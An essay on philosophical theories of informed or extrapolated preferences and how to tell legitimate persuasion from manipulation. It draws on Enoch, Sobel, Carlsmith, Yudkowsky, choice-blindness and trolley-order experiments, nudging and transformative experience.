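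Someone with all the facts might also want different things depending on how they learned them. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, raises this objection to Brandt, whose therapy calls for representing the facts as vividly as possible. The same fact can be represented vividly in several ways, which may produce different desires. Savage's experience supports the objection, since he wanted Gamble 4 when Allais described the gambles but Gamble 3 after setting out the same prizes and chances in a table.

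A defender of Brandt could respond by counting only the desires that survive every accurate presentation of the facts. This theory would be more modest than Brandt's, and more believable. Lonnie's preference for water would probably qualify, since it is hard to think of an accurate description of dehydration that would make him prefer milk. Savage's preference for Gamble 3 might not, in which case he would have no informed preference between the two gambles.

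### Galaxy Joe

Even if a fully informed self is possible, the actual person may see no reason to listen to it. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines, computing something that the ordinary Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe warily says that it is a little like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith then supposes that he must create either this world or one full of happy puppies. He leans towards the puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that he is about to make an enormous mistake.

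If informed selves have final authority, Carlsmith should defer to galaxy Joe, since he would agree with him after going through the same process. But he would also agree with whoever he became after a brainwashing, so he needs some reason to think that the process developed his values and did not replace them. With a simple robot built to make paperclips, an engineer might find the goal written in one part of its program, add knowledge elsewhere, and check that the goal was still the same. Human values aren't stored separately like this. They are tangled up with beliefs, habits and feelings. The theory relies on an informed self to sort them out, so it can't use the sorted values to check whether the informed self still has the person's values.

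Rosati had raised a similar worry about a more ordinary adviser. Someone who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy to see how much this hurts them. Her informed self must feel that empathy to know all the facts, and so may want her to stop. In Norlin's summary of the argument, she need not be moved by what her informed self wants, just as a person who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self is obsessed with it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati by treating personal ideals as part of what motivates a person. On this view, the tactless woman has a reason of her own to listen to her more empathetic self if she would like to be kinder, but the reply gives her no such reason if she lacks that ideal.

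Yudkowsky anticipated something like galaxy Joe in 2004. He calls an extrapolation long-distance when the present person would find the result "blankly incomprehensible", rather than outrageous or annoying, and he would give such a result more power to forbid actions than to require them. Suppose humanity's unimaginably distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not be a reason for people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. By the same rule, galaxy Joe could warn Carlsmith against smashing the mirrors, but would need much stronger credentials to tell him to build them.

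This is a sensible precaution, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the informed self's wishes define what a person should want. If they do, it shouldn't matter whether the person can understand them. Yudkowsky can answer that long extrapolations are more likely to go wrong, so a wish the person can't understand is a warning sign. That would justify caution about anyone's estimate of what galaxy Joe wants, but Carlsmith's doubts remain even if the estimate is perfect.

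Shemmer's condition on advice addresses these doubts more directly. He accepts that the actual person may not be able to follow the justification for a piece of advice, but requires that someone they have good reason to trust could, at least in principle. Otherwise the advice becomes an imposition. A doctor who understands dehydration could vouch for Lonnie-Plus, but galaxy Joe would need the support of beings much like himself, and Carlsmith has no more reason to trust them than to trust galaxy Joe. Shemmer doesn't think the condition rescues Railton's theory, arguing that the resulting account of what is good for people clashes with ordinary intuitions.

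### Enoch's watch

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked what reason these theorists have to improve the person at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It makes sense to improve a procedure when the procedure tracks a truth that doesn't depend on it. People put a new battery in a watch because the time is the same whatever the watch shows.
2. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct, and nobody would have this reason to replace the battery.
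3. According to the theories in question, informed desires make things good for a person. There is no independent good for the desires to track.
4. These theories therefore can't justify idealization in the way that people justify replacing the battery.
5. The other justifications that their defenders might offer also fail, unless the theorist is openly revising the ordinary idea of value.
6. Without such a revision, idealization is an arbitrary patch on the theory.

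Most of the dispute is about the fifth step. One possible justification is that informed desires match people's convictions about what is good far better than uninformed ones do. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many theories could be built to give the right answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Another possible justification is that people already trust their desires more once they have looked into the options. Enoch says this is because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent good to discover. His exception for revisionary theories matters a good deal because, as Sobel notes, Brandt and Railton both offered their theories as revisionary.

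Railton could also object to the third step. He holds that Lonnie-Plus recommends water because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings, and that these facts make water good for Lonnie whether or not anyone imagines a Lonnie-Plus. Railton compares this to radioactive decay, where a fully informed physicist would put the chance of a certain decay at one in five because it is one in five. But on Railton's theory, certain facts about Lonnie are grounds for an interest because they would lead Lonnie-Plus to want something for him. Enoch can still ask why Lonnie-Plus's reactions should determine which facts count, when Lonnie has reactions of his own.

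### Sobel's ice cream

Sobel replies that idealization does track an independent truth, but only the ordinary truth about what the option would be like. Suppose researchers want to know which flavour of ice cream a woman likes best. They might have her clear her palate between samples, keep her equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They take these precautions so that she responds to the ice cream itself, and they needn't know in advance which flavour she ought to prefer, or believe that there is one.

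In another of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. If her desire would disappear once she had an accurate picture, Sobel thinks that, in a sense, she never wanted the marriage she would actually have. He suggests that people mean this when they say they did not "really" want something.

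Enoch had also argued that these theories are meant to connect what is good for a person with the actual person, which makes actual desires the natural place to start. Sobel replies that people feel alienated from some of their actual desires, as the unwilling addict does from his craving, but rarely from what they would want if they knew more. A visitor who asks the locals where to eat, for example, doesn't fear that their answer will give her a desire that isn't her own. Judging by the title of his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch was unconvinced.

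Sobel seems to have found a reason for idealizing that doesn't assume an independent good. It explains why a theorist would correct someone's false beliefs about an option and give them a vivid sense of what it involves. But many of these theories also change other things about the person. Fred is mistaken about his own motive, but his picture of Steve's death may be accurate in every detail, and learning his real motive wouldn't improve it. Savage wasn't wrong about what any of the gambles would pay. Sobel's reason therefore supports the first of Yudkowsky's three directions much better than the other two. A theorist who wants to include self-knowledge needs another reason, such as the fact that Fred already rejects hatred as a motive for killing.

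Sobel credits an anonymous referee with a simpler explanation of the ice cream test. The woman had all along wanted a flavour she would enjoy, and the tasting only showed her which one it was. If information always works like this, theorists don't need imaginary selves. They can count the intrinsic desires people actually have and use information only to identify the means of satisfying them, as the philosopher Donald Hubin proposes. Sobel answers that Enoch can't use this point, because Enoch thinks Hubin's preference for intrinsic desires needs justifying just as much as idealization does. This may be a fair answer to Enoch, but it doesn't show that Sobel's theory is better than Hubin's.

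The two theories differ most clearly over people who would come to care about something new. Suppose a man has no interest in birds, but would love watching them for its own sake if he spent a morning in a marsh. For Sobel, birdwatching is already good for him, because he would want it if he knew what it was like. Hubin can say this only if birdwatching would satisfy a desire the man already has, perhaps for absorbing hobbies. Sobel's verdict is more natural if the man only learns what birdwatching is like that morning. If the morning also changes him, it is less clear that his later enthusiasm is evidence of what he was like before. By Sobel's own account, the reason for idealizing is also weaker wherever an accurate forecast is impossible, as he had argued it was with first kisses.

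### When an argument should win

If these theories are right, a good argument can override a stated preference only because it brings the person closer to what they would want with full information. When the surgeon tells the patient with the injured knee that the operation fully cures only 40% of injuries like hers, she asks for physiotherapy instead. Her new request deserves more weight than the old one if she would still make it after learning everything else relevant to the choice. The fact that it is more recent doesn't give it more weight, and neither does how sure she now feels.

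True statements can also move a person further from her informed preference. Suppose the same patient first asks for physiotherapy, and the surgeon tells her, truthfully, that his hospital gets the best results in the country. She switches to surgery. Then she learns that those results come from patients with a different injury, and switches back. The surgeon's remark had given her more information but moved her away from what she would want with all of it. A persuader could have left her there without lying, by choosing which truths to mention.

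Harsanyi says that informed preferences are theoretical constructs and can't be observed as choices can. So nobody can directly see how close a person's preferences are to the ones they would have with full information. Anyone who says an argument has brought a person closer is predicting that the person would keep their new preference as they learned more. The patient's agreement with the surgeon doesn't test that prediction, but she can test it by looking for the facts he left out.

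These theories also allow a limited sense in which someone may have wanted a thing all along. Lonnie's body needed water before anyone told him so, and he would have wanted himself to drink it if he had known. This works only if the extrapolation starts from the person as they were before the argument. Arbital's example is a pill that makes people want to kill. Someone who has taken it might approve of killing even after long reflection, but that wouldn't make killing right, because the standard comes from the mind they had before they took it. The same goes for Beth, whose dean had brainwashers give her a new set of values. To claim that she would have chosen them with full information, he has to show that this was true of her when she turned him down.

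## Whether the later view deserves more weight than the earlier one

Someone who changes their mind after hearing an argument usually still knows everything they knew before, plus something more. Once Fred has looked inside the boxes, for example, he remembers his guess and also knows what was wrong with it. If he explained the change to his earlier self, his earlier self would have to agree.

The later view deserves more weight because of what the person has learned since the earlier one, so it loses that advantage if they have forgotten something important. A tenant who spends January wiping mould off her bedroom wall may resolve to leave, then renew the lease in July because the flat is sunny and she has forgotten the mould. Tiredness can also make the later view worse. A juror who holds out for two days and gives in at midnight may have heard nothing new since the first morning. And new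 information can be one-sided, as when someone spends an afternoon with a salesman and learns mostly reasons to buy.

Even a rested person with a good memory and honest advisers may not have heard every argument. If the most recent view always had authority, it would have it only until the person next changed their mind. Asking what the person would think after hearing every argument may not resolve this, because the answer may depend on the order in which they heard them.

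### Three arguments about a farm

Suppose Rosa has inherited a farm and must decide whether to sell it. She is going to hear three arguments:

- **A:** The farm loses money every year and her children need the money, so she should sell.
- **B:** She promised her dying father that she would keep the farm, so she must keep it.
- **C:** A promise doesn't bind someone who had no fair chance to refuse, and nobody could have refused her father.

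Rosa would find any of three arguments, A, B and C, convincing if she heard it alone. B conflicts with both A and C, which are compatible with each other. She accepts each argument she hears unless it conflicts with one she has already accepted.

If she heard only A and B, the first would win. With all three, there are six possible orders.

| Order in which Rosa hears them | Arguments she accepts | Decision |
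|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A and C | Sell |
| A, C, B | A and C | Sell |
| C, A, B | A and C | Sell |
| C, B, A | A and C | Sell |
| B, A, C | B | Keep |
| B, C, A | B | Keep |

Rosa could want either of two things after hearing every argument, even though nobody has deceived her or kept anything from her. Both outcomes are stable, because hearing the arguments again would only lead her to reject the same ones. Both are also consistent, and she would endorse either on reflection, since the arguments she rejected still look wrong beside those she holds.

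Her rule makes her stubborn, but the opposite rule is no better. If she accepted every new argument and dropped whatever conflicted with it, anyone could change her mind by repeating an old argument, and she would never reach a settled view. Weighing the arguments would be more sensible. Suppose she gives A a weight of 3, B a weight of 4 and C a weight of 2, and accepts the compatible set with the largest total weight. Once she has heard all three, in any order, she will sell, because A and C together outweigh B by 5 to 4.

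Even with weighing, a new view can still be worse than the one before. If Rosa hears A, then B, then C, she decides to sell the farm, then to keep it, then to sell it after all. When she decided to keep it, she knew more than she had at first, but judged by her final view, her first decision was better. Weighing also removes the effect of order only if the weights don't depend on what she heard first.

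### Defending an answer one never gave

People can also acquire a new view without hearing any argument for it, and then supply the arguments themselves. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) studied this through choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for another.

Researchers stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a survey on a clipboard. Each person rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general moral principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news. When participants folded the first page over the clipboard, a lightly glued slip of paper stuck to the back, uncovering new wording that reversed two of the statements. The experimenter then asked them to turn back to that page, read out three of their answers, including those to the two reversed statements,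 and explain them. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

Participants corrected 44% of the reversed answers about principles and 50% of those about current issues, and 69% of participants let at least one reversal stand. Even when the original answer was a 1 or a 9, they missed the change about a third of the time. Based on ratings of their explanations by three people who didn't know the original answers, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at catching the reversals.

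Politeness probably doesn't explain much of this. The experimenters stressed that they had no agenda. Afterwards they asked increasingly pointed questions about whether anything had seemed wrong, and they counted even a belated suspicion as a correction. But the participants may have had real opinions and still fallen for the trick. People normally have good reason to trust a form they filled in a few minutes ago. A participant who sees a 9 in her own handwriting may assume she had a reason for writing it and then come up with one.

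The participants in the park learned about the trick immediately, so the study couldn't show whether their new views would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week before revealing the trick. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, people used a tablet to mark their views on political proposals, and the tablet then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only read out and confirmed the answers the tablet showed them, while the other half also explained them. Everyone then rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later, and again after about a week.

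Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. The table gives the share of later answers that fell on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original view.

| Original answer | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
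| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The first row exaggerates the effect, because people were more likely to accept a change to a view they held with little confidence. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones, since the tablet selected at random which to alter. In the first experiment, altering an answer moved the person's later view on a 100-point scale by about 13 points after a few minutes and about 5 after a week. In the second, it moved the view by about 12 points after a few minutes and about 7 after a week. These effects are modest, but nobody had given these people any reason to change their minds.

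Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who had to explain it moved about 10 points further than those who only confirmed it, and this gap had not clearly narrowed a week later. Their reasons can't have produced the answer, which came from the tablet, but giving reasons seems to have strengthened their attachment to it. Being able to defend a new view fluently is therefore weak evidence of having good grounds for it. These participants also no longer knew everything they had known before, since they had lost track of their earlier opinion.

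Still, the last row of the table shows that people weren't inventing all their political opinions on the spot. When the tablet didn't change an answer, more than four in five stayed on the same side of the scale for a week.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether people trained in philosophy are less influenced by the order in which they consider cases. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two versions of the trolley problem, a puzzle about killing one person to save five, in random order and rated how morally bad each action was. Everyone read Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. They also read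 either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path.

When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave Switch and Push the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop came first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no reliable difference in the size of this order effect between philosophers and other participants.

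Order changed people's view of Switch more than their view of Push. On a scale where 7 is extremely bad, Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, while Push averaged 5.5 and 5.2. People who had just condemned pushing the hiker seem to have judged the switch more harshly to be consistent, much as Rosa tests each new argument against what she already accepts. But approving of the switch did little to make pushing seem acceptable, because order matters most for judgements that people hold less firmly.

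Half the participants received instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before they saw the question. They took about twice as long as the others, and reflection did change their answers: 39% gave both cases the same rating, compared with 54% of those without the instructions. But the order in which they saw the cases affected their answers just as much as it affected the other group's. Order also affected philosophers who said they were experts on the trolley problem, or that they had already held a stable opinion about it.

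Wording had an even larger effect. In another question, participants chose between saving a quarter or a third of the people in danger for certain and a gamble that would save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the question described how many would die, and 32% when it described how many would be saved.

Full-information theories involve far more reflection than a minute or two with an online survey. The philosophers who claimed a stable opinion had presumably thought about the problem for longer, but a person can be wrong about how stable their opinions are. There is also less evidence that the order of cases affects whether people endorse general principles. In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. 62% endorsed it after seeing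 the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. In their 2015 study the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The later study had too few people in comparable conditions to show which result was right.

### A weekend of balanced discussion

The order of arguments should matter less when people can hear several sides, question them and return to points they dismissed earlier. The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls give people this opportunity. In 2019, for an experiment called America in One Room, hundreds of registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend discussing five national issues using balanced briefing materials. A control group answered the same survey questions without attending. Republicans and Democrats who attended moved closer together on many of the policies that had divided them most.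 A year later, attendees still differed from the control group in how they voted.

The control group makes it unlikely that the week's news explains the change, but it can't show how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from the people the participants were with, or whether different briefing materials would have led them to different views. A lasting change isn't necessarily an improvement, since some of the false answers in the tablet experiments still had an effect a week later. A better reason to give these later views some weight is that the participants had met people who disagreed with them and could answer back.

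### Spread, muddle and distance

Predicting what someone would want after reflection is easier in some cases than in others. Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how much to trust such a prediction, though he calls them ad hoc and expects better ones to replace them.

Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can predict today. If the six orders in Rosa's table are equally likely, she has a two-thirds chance of deciding to sell the farm and a one-third chance of deciding to keep it.

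Muddle is how much a person's wishes contradict each other. In Yudkowsky's example, someone would not want a banana if they got one, but would complain indignantly if they didn't. Rosa's wishes would be muddled if she would regret selling the farm and regret keeping it just as much.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. The distance is short for Fred's wish for box B and long for the wish to preserve cheesecakes.

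A later view can be a short distance from the present one and still be hard to predict. Rosa could easily understand either decision about the farm, but nobody can say which she will reach. Imagining a better version of someone sometimes reduces this spread, but not always. Yudkowsky describes a person who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. However, someone who hasn't decided what sort of person to become may be unpredictable on hundreds of other questions too.

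When humanity's future choices are hard to predict, Yudkowsky would keep options open until people have made those choices. The same advice suits Rosa, who could rent out the land for a year instead of selling it, since a sale would be much harder to undo.

All three measures concern how well someone can forecast the result of reflection. Doing well on them doesn't establish that the process of reflection deserves trust. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists, who care about other people only as far as it serves themselves. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would convert her. The prediction has little spread, her new outlook needn't contradict itself, and she understands what an egoist is. She still has to decide whether reading the book would count as learning something or as losing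 her values.

### Choosing which reflection to trust

If the woman reads the novel, she will probably say it opened her eyes, but Beth was just as content with her values after the brainwashing. Carlsmith points out that asking which process the altruist's improved self would recommend is circular, since someone must first choose the process that improves her. Asking what she thinks now avoids the circle, but she may be undecided or mistaken about how to reflect.

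Carlsmith concludes that people have to choose, at least in part, which reflection to trust. He can treat what his various improved selves would want like the opinions of advisers, which inform him but don't bind him. He would readily listen to a version of himself who had seen much more of the world and of other people's lives. The more that version resembled galaxy Joe, the less confident he would be in its advice. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

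Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, reaches a similar position using the example of an environmentalist called Greenie. With full information and consistent values, Greenie might become a marine biologist, a banker who invests in green technology, or an eco-terrorist. These ideal selves could vote on what she should do. Horne objects that hardly anyone could work out the result, and that Greenie might not be drawn to an option they supported for conflicting reasons. Horne would let the actual Greenie decide which of her ideal selves to trust.

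This leaves the final choice to someone whose ignorance and inconsistency were the reason for imagining ideal selves. Horne replies that Greenie is choosing only among selves who are already informed and consistent, so her choice can't bring back the mistakes they have corrected. That is a fair answer about mistakes of fact. But the solution also requires that Greenie would respond to the candidates in a definite way, and the trolley experiments give some reason to doubt that she would. She might choose whichever of the biologist and the banker she considered first.

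Saying that people partly choose their standard also has a drawback. If Rosa decides to be someone who keeps her promises whatever the consequences, she may be sincere and may never regret it. But her decision settled a question that had been open, so she can't also say that it revealed what she had wanted all along.

One reply to Carlsmith, which he thinks is reasonable, is that people can improve themselves in small steps and approve each step before they take it. Rosa might start by getting some sleep, then read the farm's accounts, then talk to her brother, deciding after each step what to do next. The altruist could decline to open the novel. Nobody would have to defer to a distant version of themselves they can't understand, and a bad step would do limited harm if the person noticed it in time.

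Small steps don't remove the effect of order, however. In all six rows of the table, Rosa approved of every step as she took it, yet she still reached two different decisions. Many small changes can also add up to one that the person would have refused at the start. Rosa could guard against this by asking at each stage whether she would have accepted her current view at the beginning. But that would also rule out changes that people can appreciate only afterwards, such as coming to love the piano after years of hated lessons.

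The person who proposed small steps admits that they help most early on, while there are obvious problems to fix. After that, someone still has to decide which further changes count as improvements. The early steps are easier to trust because they don't depend on that decision. For example, Rosa has reason to sleep and to read the accounts whichever argument she heard first.

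## Telling a good reason from manipulation

Extrapolated volition is based on what a person would want given time to consider more arguments, but some things that would change a person's mind are not reasons. Arbital gives the example of a rotating spiral of pixels that hacks the viewer's brain. To exclude these, Yudkowsky separates "valid arguments" from "arguments that merely change our minds" by whatever conditions the person would endorse, but he doesn't say what those conditions are. Logical validity isn't enough, because it requires only that a conclusion follow from its premises, and a salesman can reason flawlessly from the few facts he has chosen to mention.

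In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) asked whether there is anything wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation between people who disagree. Almost everyone would say no. He then asked whether there is anything wrong with brainwashing people into obedient followers who will betray their old ideals, and most people would say yes. His puzzle was how to judge a pleasant ten-minute conversation that brainwashes someone. He thought that no human could rewrite most people's goals in ten minutes but that an AI might, and he pointed out that people have fallen in love in less time.

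People approve of such conversations, but Armstrong warns that it is hard to know how much their approval depends on what they expect to follow. A woman who agrees to the chat wants it as she imagines it, much as Fred wanted box A. But a doctor with a test result can overturn someone's plans for life in one minute without brainwashing them, so a large, fast change isn't enough to make a conversation brainwashing. Brainwashing seems to differ in how the words produce the change, and philosophers try to describe that difference in their accounts of manipulation.

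### Influence that bypasses reason

Ordinary manipulators often rely on their victims' reasoning, although manipulation is commonly thought to bypass it. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to attract religious voters. His plan works only if the voters infer that he is like them and see this as a reason to vote for him. Hypnosis and subliminal advertising would be clear examples of bypassing reason if they worked as well as people imagine, but they almost certainly don't, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation.

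Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence the target isn't, and couldn't easily become, conscious of. Their definition fits the candidate if his real opinions count as part of the influence. It doesn't fit a teenager who nags her father for a new phone, because he knows what she is doing and why.

If every non-rational influence counted as manipulation, the nagging would count, but so would too much else. A smoker may learn nothing new from a graphic picture of what smoking does. A parent who asks a child "How would you feel if someone did that to you?" is appealing to imagination more than evidence. And Denny, who wanted a piano until he pictured the children his money could save, would have to call anyone who helped him picture them a manipulator.

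### Feelings that fit the facts

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed an account that deals better with vivid pictures. He held that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion does if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can fall short too, when a person dwells on something that matters little to the choice. A smoker who sees a diseased lung and feels afraid has an emotion that fits the danger, so nobody has manipulated her. In another of Gorin's cases, officials want a law that will consolidate their power and enrich their patrons. They frighten the public through a compliant press, then present the law as a security measure. This is manipulation because they use fear to make the law seem more valuable than it is.

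Noggle judges influence by the influencer's own standards, so *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls his account influencer-centred. It correctly counts Iago as a manipulator, because he convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful while knowing that she isn't. But it implies that a preacher who sincerely believes in hell and terrifies a child with it isn't manipulating the child.

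Other philosophers ask whether the belief or feeling is faulty, whatever the influencer thinks. By that test, the preacher would be a manipulator if there is no hell. But in a dispute about values, applying the test requires already knowing which feelings are appropriate. A charity and a piano dealer would disagree about how much the thought of distant children should move Denny, and each could accuse the other of manipulating him. When the question is what Denny wants, the fairest measure seems to be the standards he held before either of them spoke to him, although he may never have worked them out.

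Those standards also help in judging true statements. Gorin imagines Ms Jackson, who is ninety and has perhaps six months to live. She still wants every treatment that might help, including a costly one for an ailment that isn't life-threatening. Her doctor has already decided not to provide it, but he wants her to think the choice was hers. He truthfully tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do, and she decides it is too risky. She could work out the other figure, but the wording has led her to a decision that conflicts with her values.

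Some defenders of such framing point out that a doctor has to present the figures one way or the other, and that even a doctor who gives both must say one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people. That doesn't excuse him if he uses the bumping as cover to shove a rival out of the door, so that the rival will be late for a job interview.

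### Pressure

Nagging and sulking work by making refusal unpleasant. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King placed this kind of manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. In their example, a doctor makes clear to a patient that refusing a drug would upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but agrees in order to have a better relationship with the doctor.

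Pressure like this can change what people ask for without changing their minds. The patient agreed but still has the same opinion of the drug, and asking what the patient would do if the doctor didn't mind either way would reveal this. Someone who keeps offering good arguments after the listener has asked him to stop is a nuisance, but persistence alone isn't manipulation.

In a 2025 book, Noggle argues that trickery and pressure both manipulate people by inducing a mistake. In trickery the mistake is a faulty belief or feeling, while in pressure it is weakness of will, when a person gives in against their own better judgement. That describes a father who thinks his daughter shouldn't have the phone but buys it because she nags him. But another father, nagged just as much, might sensibly decide that a quiet month is worth the price of the phone, and he would not be making a mistake. The philosopher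 Shlomo Cohen thinks that no definition will cover every case. In his view, influence is more manipulative the more closely it resembles operating a machine, and much manipulation is harmless, such as soothing a nervous person's insecurities at a social occasion.

### Good arguments with bad motives

Gorin argues that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons and sound arguments. He uses the case of Jacques, who believes in God and is convinced that without God he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the most powerful arguments against God's existence. Jacques reflects on them and kills himself. James didn't impair his cousin's reasoning, but he left unchallenged the belief that most needed questioning, that a life without God isn't worth living.

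Gorin's next case avoids the objection that James exploited a bad reason. A man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months, and prepares by giving her sensible advice and sound arguments so that she will trust him. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating her all along, which seems right, even though his advice was good and she would be foolish to abandon it if she discovered the plot.

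Whether someone manipulated her is therefore a separate question from whether she should keep her new views. Gorin also describes a severely depressed patient who struggles to make a decision that fits her considered judgement, so her doctor uses framing to help her make it. He counts this as manipulation but doesn't think it is wrong. Honest people can also lead someone away from their considered judgement, as when a friend sincerely repeats a false statistic. Manipulation is a reason to check a new preference, but it doesn't prove that the old one was closer to what the person would want on reflection.

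### Approval after the event

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized nudges, which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices without coercion. They proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) considers the objection that a nudge can lead to an experience that changes a person's values. If she then judges the nudge by her new values, she may approve of it only because it changed her.

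A person's later approval is weak evidence that they were given a good argument, because successful brainwashing produces approval too. Beth's brainwashers gave her a love of hard work. Judged by that value, they did her a favour, so she could easily approve of what they did. Carlsmith similarly argues that someone who can brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips can probably also get that person to describe the process as seeing the light. Regret is more informative, since competent brainwashers would have prevented it.

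Carlsmith's novel has no false statements or bad logic, but it turns its readers into egoists. An altruist can't decide whether to read it by predicting that she will be glad she did. Her horror at the prospect doesn't settle the matter either, because a man who despises foreigners might be just as horrified to learn that a year abroad would make him fond of them, and most people would think the year had taught him something.

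Carlsmith gives a similar case about pleasure. People who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come to see time there as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. These signals are the same kind that come with travel, good food or love. Someone who now cares more about other things learns that the machine would change her mind too. The machine might addict her, or it might show her how good these experiences are.

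Knowing what she could still appreciate afterwards would help. If she could still feel the appeal of her friends and her work, and chose the machine anyway, she would be comparing two things she knew. If the machine had dulled her to everything else, her enthusiasm would be weak evidence of how bliss compares with friendship. The same question applies to the novel's readers, who may have answered their old concern for other people or just stopped feeling it. The test is incomplete because, as Rosati argued, one person may be unable to appreciate some lives together.

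### Vampires and parents

People sometimes have to choose such a change without knowing what it will be like. Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines a person who has one chance to become a vampire, of a kind that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All the person's friends and relatives have converted. They say it is fabulous, but that no human can understand what it is like.

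In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that having a first child is usually both epistemically and personally transformative. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what a thing is like and nothing else could have taught them. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, is an example. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. People calculating expected utility are normally unsure of the probabilities, but a prospective parent may know the probabilities and still be unable to fill in the utilities, because she doesn't know what the outcome will be like for her.

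Critics think Paul exaggerates this ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's argument that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that such a person may already have gone through the transformation. Other critics imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe the experience. It seems rational to look. But people who look presumably judge the experience by the values they already had, while the vampires may be judging by values they acquired when they converted.

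Suppose a woman without children rates her present life at 80 and life as a parent at 30. If she has a child, she will come to rate life as a parent at 95, and if she doesn't, she will still rate her life at 80. A rule of maximizing her later satisfaction favours having the child. Paul worries that following such a rule would require the woman to give up who she is now. Pettigrew suggests giving some weight to the values a person holds at each stage of life. If present and later values count equally, life with a child scores (30 + 95)/2 = 62.5, and life without one scores 80. Having the child scores higher only if her later values get more than about 77% of the weight. Paul objects that this treats a future self like a different person. The calculation also assumes that a 95 on her later scale means the same as a 95 on her present one.

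*As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) concludes that for choices like this, people's own judgement gives no unique answer, because they might be happy either way. Someone who talked this woman into having a child could expect her thanks, and so could someone who talked her out of it. But parenthood isn't a kind of brainwashing, because she can know that it will change her and decide that she wants the change.

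### Disclosure, counterargument and delay

A person who suspects that someone has manipulated them into changing their mind can find out how the change happened, listen to the best case for their old view, or wait. The table gives rough guesses, not experimental results, about which changes would survive each test.

| Source of the change | Learning how it happened | Best counterargument | Delay |
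|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor's "10% do not survive" | Probably not | Probably not | Perhaps |
| Fear that officials stirred up to pass a law | Probably not | Perhaps | Probably not, if they stop |
| A teenager's nagging | Yes | Yes | Probably not, if she stops |
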